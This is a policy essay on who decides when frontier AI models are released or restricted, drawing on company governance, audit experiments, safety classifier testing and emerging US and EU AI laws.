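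Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became expensive. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer limits, would make Anthropic and OpenAI reconsider their safeguards.

Anthropic also assesses its own progress towards its stated purpose in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. Her examples of progress include Claude's protein designs and its help to teams fighting Ebola. These annual reports would be a better guide to whether restrictions were worthwhile if they estimated how much useful research the safeguards had prevented.

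### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, whereas Anthropic's trust has no general power to halt releases.

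Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated substitute still ordinarily makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The foundation's committee would therefore often have to overrule a decision Altman had already made.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced this risk by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board.

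OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement gives outsiders a chance to object, whereas Anthropic's rule allows two bodies to refuse. A company could adopt both rules, but neither fully prevents companies from treating each other's latest releases as reasons to relax their requirements a little more.

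Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets "critical capability levels" in fields that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company must make a case that the model is safe, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The governance bodies the framework names are internal councils. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes through special shares. They could support an expensive delay, as Anthropic's founders could, but no trust or foundation backs them.

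| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual decision on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or substitute | Internal councils |
| Special power over a release | Board and trust must approve if the case relies on rivals' risks | Foundation's safety committee can halt it | None outside the company |
| Separate body that elects directors | Trust elects four of seven | Foundation elects all | None |
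| Public benefit status | Yes | Yes | No |

### Authority to pause

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes three tests of a company's safety promises: whether anyone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the delay, and whether bypassing the rules has consequences.

To pass the test of authority, a company should decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides the pause should record their name and reasons before the release, because Sharma doesn't want a chief executive to be able to explain the decision only afterwards.

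Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, but it gives nobody the power to make an unwilling chief executive pause. The board could force a pause by replacing him, but that is a drastic step if it only wants another month of testing. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper because the foundation's committee can stop a single release without removing Altman.

### Money for a 90-day delay

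Sharma suggests that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. For Anthropic, a rough estimate can start with its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and the $131 billion it had on hand before the IPO. Suppose that an on-time launch would keep revenue growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 per cent a quarter, bringing it to $25 billion. Suppose also that a delay would save no costs, which probably overstates the cost of the delay.

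| What Anthropic delays | Revenue over 90 days | Revenue lost | Share of money on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25.0 billion | – | – |
| The new model, and sales stay level | $17.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 6% |
| The new model, and a fifth of existing sales go to rivals | $13.6 billion | $11.4 billion | 9% |
| Only the new model's help with biology | $24.75 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.2% |

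The last row assumes that biology accounts for 5 per cent of sales and that an older model keeps four-fifths of that business. Anthropic could afford any of these delays. Even with no revenue, it could have covered operating costs at their third-quarter level, about $17.6 billion a quarter, for nearly two years. A restriction in one science costs so little that a shortage of money could hardly justify lifting it, but this also means the company can easily afford to keep a restriction that isn't needed.

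Anthropic's financing contracts could make a long delay much more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If flat sales made Anthropic miss a target and Google withheld all $30 billion, the delay would cost $38 billion, or 29 per cent of the money on hand. Interest on the Broadcom notes, which pay for Anthropic's use of chips, would add about $0.9 billion over 90 days if the company had borrowed the full $42 billion. That interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it accrues.

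Shareholders could lose far more than the company would. If a quarter without growth led investors to cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 per cent, its owners would lose $100 billion, more than 12 times the lost revenue. A manager with $5 million of shares would lose $500,000. The company could easily afford the delay, but the people deciding on it would have a strong personal reason to avoid it. Sharma's exercise therefore also covers how a delay would affect pay. A board could promise in advance that a safety delay won't reduce anyone's bonus, but it can't guarantee the share price.

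### Consequences for breaking the rules

Sharma wants any bypass of a safeguard to be reported promptly to a board committee, which would penalise unauthorised overrides and require a plan to correct the problem. Anthropic has reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a set of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests. The lapse was minor and Anthropic was open about it, but the company responded by extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

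After a serious breach, the trust could replace the directors it elects, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's history suggests how difficult that might be, even for a board with the legal power to do it. Its board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

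Many of the employees who demanded Altman's return also had money at stake. Newspapers reported at the time that OpenAI staff had been expecting to sell shares to investors at a high price, and that the crisis put the sale at risk. The employees may have sincerely believed he was the best person to lead the company. But a board that stops a profitable release may face opposition from both investors and staff.

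### Dissent among staff

Some staff want their companies to be more careful. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published five days after Anthropic's listing, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

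Anonymous sources can describe a dispute, but they can't establish how many people are on each side, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Their accounts agree with what some senior people have said openly, including Anthropic's head of alignment research, who wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the company's delay in pre-training a model. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a good reply to employees who would keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also give the companies sole use of the best tools for mathematics, drug discovery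 and building the next model.

The dispute over Anthropic's culture had become public before then. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get developers to compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

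Anthropic expanded its channels for employees to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally about possible breaches. It also has a policy against retaliation. These channels are useful when someone ignores a rule, but less so when an executive follows the rules and makes a poor judgment. Employees who disagree with a decision can also resign and speak publicly, as Coxon did. His resignation made headlines around the world, but it removed a critic from the company's internal debates.

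Share-based pay makes each of these choices harder. Staff at technology companies usually earn their shares over several years, and if they leave, they lose any they haven't yet earned. A researcher with $3 million of unearned shares would lose them all by resigning. If she stayed, her warning became public and the share price fell 4 per cent, a colleague with $2 million of shares would lose $80,000. Colleagues might therefore wish she had kept quiet, even if they thought she was right.

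Once staff can sell their shares, they may instead feel freer to leave, as the inventors in Bernstein's study tended to do. If the most worried safety researchers sell and leave first, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Executives could then mistake the quieter debate for evidence that the risks have fallen.

A company could learn more by holding a secret ballot of its safety staff before each major release and sending the result to the trust or foundation. The researcher with $3 million at stake could then vote against the release without resigning, going to the press or letting her colleagues know. But she would still own the shares, so the ballot would probably understate how many staff would object if they had no money at stake.

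## Which outside checks could counter the bias?

An outside evaluator need not own shares in the company, as its staff often do, but may still want the company to hire them again. The best evidence on how to remove that motive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which each plant chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

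Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

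Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't due to choosing better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if audited honestly.

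Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, random checks do little if auditors can still expect more work from plants they treat leniently.

An AI regulator could copy all of this by charging developers a levy, assigning evaluators from an approved list, and having a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator falsified ten results, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that at least one of those tests was repeated. Repeating an AI test is harder than measuring smoke, though, because the result depends on how skilfully someone questions the model, so the second evaluator would need the exact questions and settings. The regulator would also have to reward accuracy about both harmless and dangerous requests, since a developer can be biased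 towards restricting too much or too little.

### Evaluators inside the company

Finished results don't show whether the company dropped a test or repeated one until it passed. An evaluator who works inside the company and can read the records of every run would catch this selective reporting, whether it favored releasing a capability or withholding it. But the evaluator would probably miss a needlessly strict safeguard if the assignment covered only catastrophic risks.

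Embedded evaluators may also grow close to the people they are checking. The Gujarat auditors visited each plant for about one day in each of three seasons, so the experiment can't show whether fixed pay would keep someone independent after a year in the same office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from other industries, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and limits on auditors selling other services to the developer. It also notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, so barring shareholders from auditing would exclude many qualified people.

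A developer can invite evaluators in, and a large customer could require this by contract, but only a law can stop the developer from sending them away. Disclosing who pays the evaluators is a weaker remedy than paying them from a central fund. In Gujarat, it was common knowledge that the plants paid their auditors, and the audits were still biased.

### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on fees from developers. They can also use classified information about how an attacker might work, so they are well placed to find cases in biology and chemistry that a developer missed. But their access to models has mostly depended on developers' cooperation, and a legislature would have to make it compulsory.

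An institute with a security mission has little reason to look for blocked research, because officials would blame it for failing to foresee an attack, while nobody would blame it if a medicine arrived a year late. An agency that funds medical research could correct for this by supplying the harmless half of each test and commenting on the results.

### Error rates and pass marks

Whenever a developer changes a safeguard, it could test the safeguard on a fixed set of questions and publish how often it blocks harmless ones and how often it misses harmful ones. Anthropic's August announcement about biology included no rate for missed cases.

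The test would have to be large. If a classifier misses none of 100 dangerous requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 dangerous requests without a miss. An outside body should hold the test requests, because a developer that had them could train its classifier to pass. The outside body should also replace some of them every year, since an old test can't measure resistance to new tricks.

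Even with accurate error rates, a company could decide after testing that whatever rates it got were good enough. It could avoid this by giving an outsider the pass mark and the number of permitted runs before testing begins. A limit of one run would stop staff from repeating a test until an inadequate safeguard passed by luck. Drug trials offer some support for this, because the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require advance registration.

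Fixing the pass mark early wouldn't help if the company chose a bad one. An outside comment period of a week or two would let biosecurity specialists argue that the mark was too lax and scientists argue that it was too strict. Developers could adopt all of these measures now, without a new law.

### Appeals by blocked scientists

Anthropic has a form for reporting mistaken blocks, but the company itself decides whether a block was a mistake. An independent panel could review a scientist's licence, laboratory and purpose, and recommend whether to grant access. It could also hear from people refused by a vetting programme such as the one Anthropic developed with the American government.

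Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post is removed by an online platform can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. Legislators could apply the same arrangement to AI models, or developers could set up a panel together.

Appeals would reveal needless restrictions, and would also reveal favouritism if the panel published its results by size of customer. But appeals, like customers' complaints, can't reveal requests that should have been blocked and weren't, so on their own they would push every rule towards release. To find those requests, the panel could match each batch of blocked requests with an equal number that the safeguard let through, and examine these with identifying details removed.

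### A board like those for dual-use research

In 2004, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on dual-use research. In 2011, the board reviewed papers from two teams that had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, it recommended that journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The following March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence, it supported full publication of both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

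The board changed its mind in response to evidence and made its divisions public. But it got involved only after the scientists had finished the experiments and written them up. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, had also funded the research.

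From 2017, a separate panel in the US health department reviewed the riskiest experiments before the government funded them. It considered only a handful of projects in its first years because the funding agencies decided what to send it. A similar panel for AI shouldn't depend on developers to choose its cases. It could review every rule that closes or reopens a whole field, such as toxicology, and publish its votes. Its members should include scientists from small laboratories and hold no shares in developers. The panel could catch a biased policy, but it would meet too rarely to notice small adjustments to a classifier.

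### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require an independent audit.

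SB 53 addresses excessive restriction mainly by requiring disclosure. Before or when releasing a model, a developer must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The developer may do this in a system card, so Anthropic's page-13 notice about AI research might well have met this requirement.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As written, the ban covers both hiding a danger and exaggerating one to justify a restriction. It exempts statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but unreasonable claim could still break the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

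New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law largely follows California's disclosure rules but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Privately held developers must also name every owner with a stake of at least 5 per cent, which could help outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Only the state can enforce the law, so scientists can't sue over a restriction they think breaks it.

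Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations, which is easier than judging whether its restrictions are wise.

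California added two laws on AI auditors in September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people can't do the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws. A software trade association opposed them because separate state standards could fragment the rules.

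Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, including for businesses that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. None of these duties requires a developer to show that its own restrictions on a model are necessary.

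### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have a new Commerce Department official license independent verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require the largest developers to be assessed at least every six months. The evaluator would send each report to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before the official saw it. Large developers would also need a yearly audit by someone with no financial interest in them, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

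The bill would let the official order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, similar to the repeat visits in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, which the Gujarat experiment did not allow. The bill would also ban developers from knowingly giving a false impression of their models' restrictions in the reports they publish at release.

The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Benefits would therefore count in favour of releasing a model, but a developer that withheld a safe one would face no penalty. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

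Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own, which leaked on 16 October, ten days before the company filed publicly for its IPO. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and require the government to get a federal court's permission to block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

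Anthropic had an obvious interest in these terms while it was preparing to sell shares. But the government's June order against Fable 5 also gave it a reason, unrelated to investors, to want a judge involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had promoted the same proposals since June. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including the security of AI companies. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the section overriding state laws.

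### Misleading investors or customers

Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, but only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A false statement about a biology restriction that costs 0.2 per cent of revenue may not meet that test, even if the restriction matters a lot to biologists. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by publishing exactly how often its safeguards miss harmful requests than by saying they are strong. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish that rate.

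Consumer law fits hidden restrictions better. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against practices that mislead customers about something important to them. A company that secretly gives paying customers worse answers could fall under these rules, and a notice deep in a technical document may not protect it. Openly disclosed restrictions are much safer legally, even if they are unnecessary.

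| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Unsafe release | Excessive restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework and risk reports | Disclosure, and a ban on misleading claims of danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Disclosure |
| Illinois | Audits start in 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | Little |
| EU | In force | Testing, risk reduction and possible withdrawal | Documentation only |
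| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed evaluators and emergency orders | Disclosure |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Evaluators and court orders | Only when the government blocks a model |
| Investor protection | In force | If false statements misled investors | The same |
| Consumer protection | In force | If false claims misled customers | Mainly hidden restrictions |

### Who pays, and who watches the government

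Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does. But companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, as they did Arthur Andersen. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A levy would avoid this problem at little cost, since a contribution of $100 million a year would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

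A levy gives the government more influence, but the government may be weak or have interests of its own. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the many duties the bill gives to one new office, from licensing evaluators to reviewing every incident report. An office with too few experts would have to rely on the companies it regulates. Independent expertise is already scarce. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined Anthropic in August. His involvement doesn't discredit the report, but it is relevant to the report's independence.

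Dividing the powers would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether evaluators were still independent of the industry. An emergency order against a model would expire after 90 days unless the government made a new finding of danger, and the government would have to justify the order at any hearing. These limits would make it harder for officials to keep a restriction for convenience, but they wouldn't apply to informal requests like the one the National Security Agency reportedly made.

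### Leaks, delay and open-weight models

A set of dangerous chemistry questions could help an attacker if it leaked. Evaluators could keep it on computers with no internet connection and publish only the error rates. For some tests, they could replace dangerous substances with harmless ones that require the same skills. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on the developers' premises. These rules would protect secrets but make it harder for others to check the auditor, so a government institute should be able to repeat the most sensitive tests.

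Checks also take time, and delays hurt patients and researchers as well as shareholders. But most checks don't require a developer to wait for permission. In an emergency, a developer could tighten a safeguard immediately, with the change expiring after 60 days unless an outside evaluator supports it. Without the expiry date, the quickest way to avoid scrutiny would be to leave every restriction in place. The developer could loosen a safeguard as soon as the safeguard passed the agreed test.

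Blocking an answer that open-weight models also give protects nobody. Evaluators should therefore give the same questions to the restricted model and the best open-weight model, and count only the additional help that the restricted model provides. A developer eager to release will tend to overrate the open-weight model, so it shouldn't run this comparison alone.

The law is inconsistent on whether a developer can justify a release by pointing to another company's model. California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind. The FRONTIER Act's summary mentions only help that is "not otherwise publicly available", which might let a developer point to a free model. California's rule stops companies from using each other's releases as an excuse, but it could also keep a restriction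 in place long after the restriction has stopped doing any good.

### A record for a chemistry safeguard

Suppose a developer wants to relax a chemistry safeguard ten weeks before it sells shares. On the day of the decision, it could publish a one-page record like this invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 4 March 2027 | Let the strongest model answer questions about running industrial reactions on a larger scale. Continue to block questions about making or spreading poisons. |
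| Reason | The old rule blocks routine work on heat control and solvent recycling. |
| Pass mark, set on 1 February | The new classifier may miss at most 12 of 3,000 dangerous requests, in one run. |
| Evidence | An evaluator chosen by the regulator ran the test on 15 February. A second evaluator repeated a fifth of it and got the same results. |
| False positives | Down from 6,000 to 1,000 of 20,000 harmless requests (30% to 5%). |
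| Missed cases | Up from 6 to 9 of 3,000 dangerous requests (0.2% to 0.3%). |
| Expected effect | In a million real requests, 100 of them dangerous, the change unblocks about 250,000 harmless requests and misses 0.1 more dangerous ones. It is worthwhile unless a missed case does more than 2.5 million times as much harm as a false positive. |
| Free alternatives | The best open-weight model gave equally useful answers to 4 of the 9 missed requests. |
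| Financial interests | The company expects $15 million a year in extra revenue. Two pesticide makers asked for the change. Five of the seven reviewers own shares, and the share sale is on 13 May. |
| Recusal | The engineer who works with one of the pesticide makers presented evidence and left before the vote. |
| Dissent | Two reviewers voted against. All three additional misses involved someone posing as a safety inspector, and they wanted the company to fix this first. |
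| Reply to dissent | The company will retrain the classifier by 1 April and publish a new test result. The majority thought the benefit of acting now outweighed the risk of waiting four weeks for the fix. |
| Review date | 29 April, two weeks before the share sale, so that the company can't leave bad news until afterwards. The old rule returns if nobody completes the review. |
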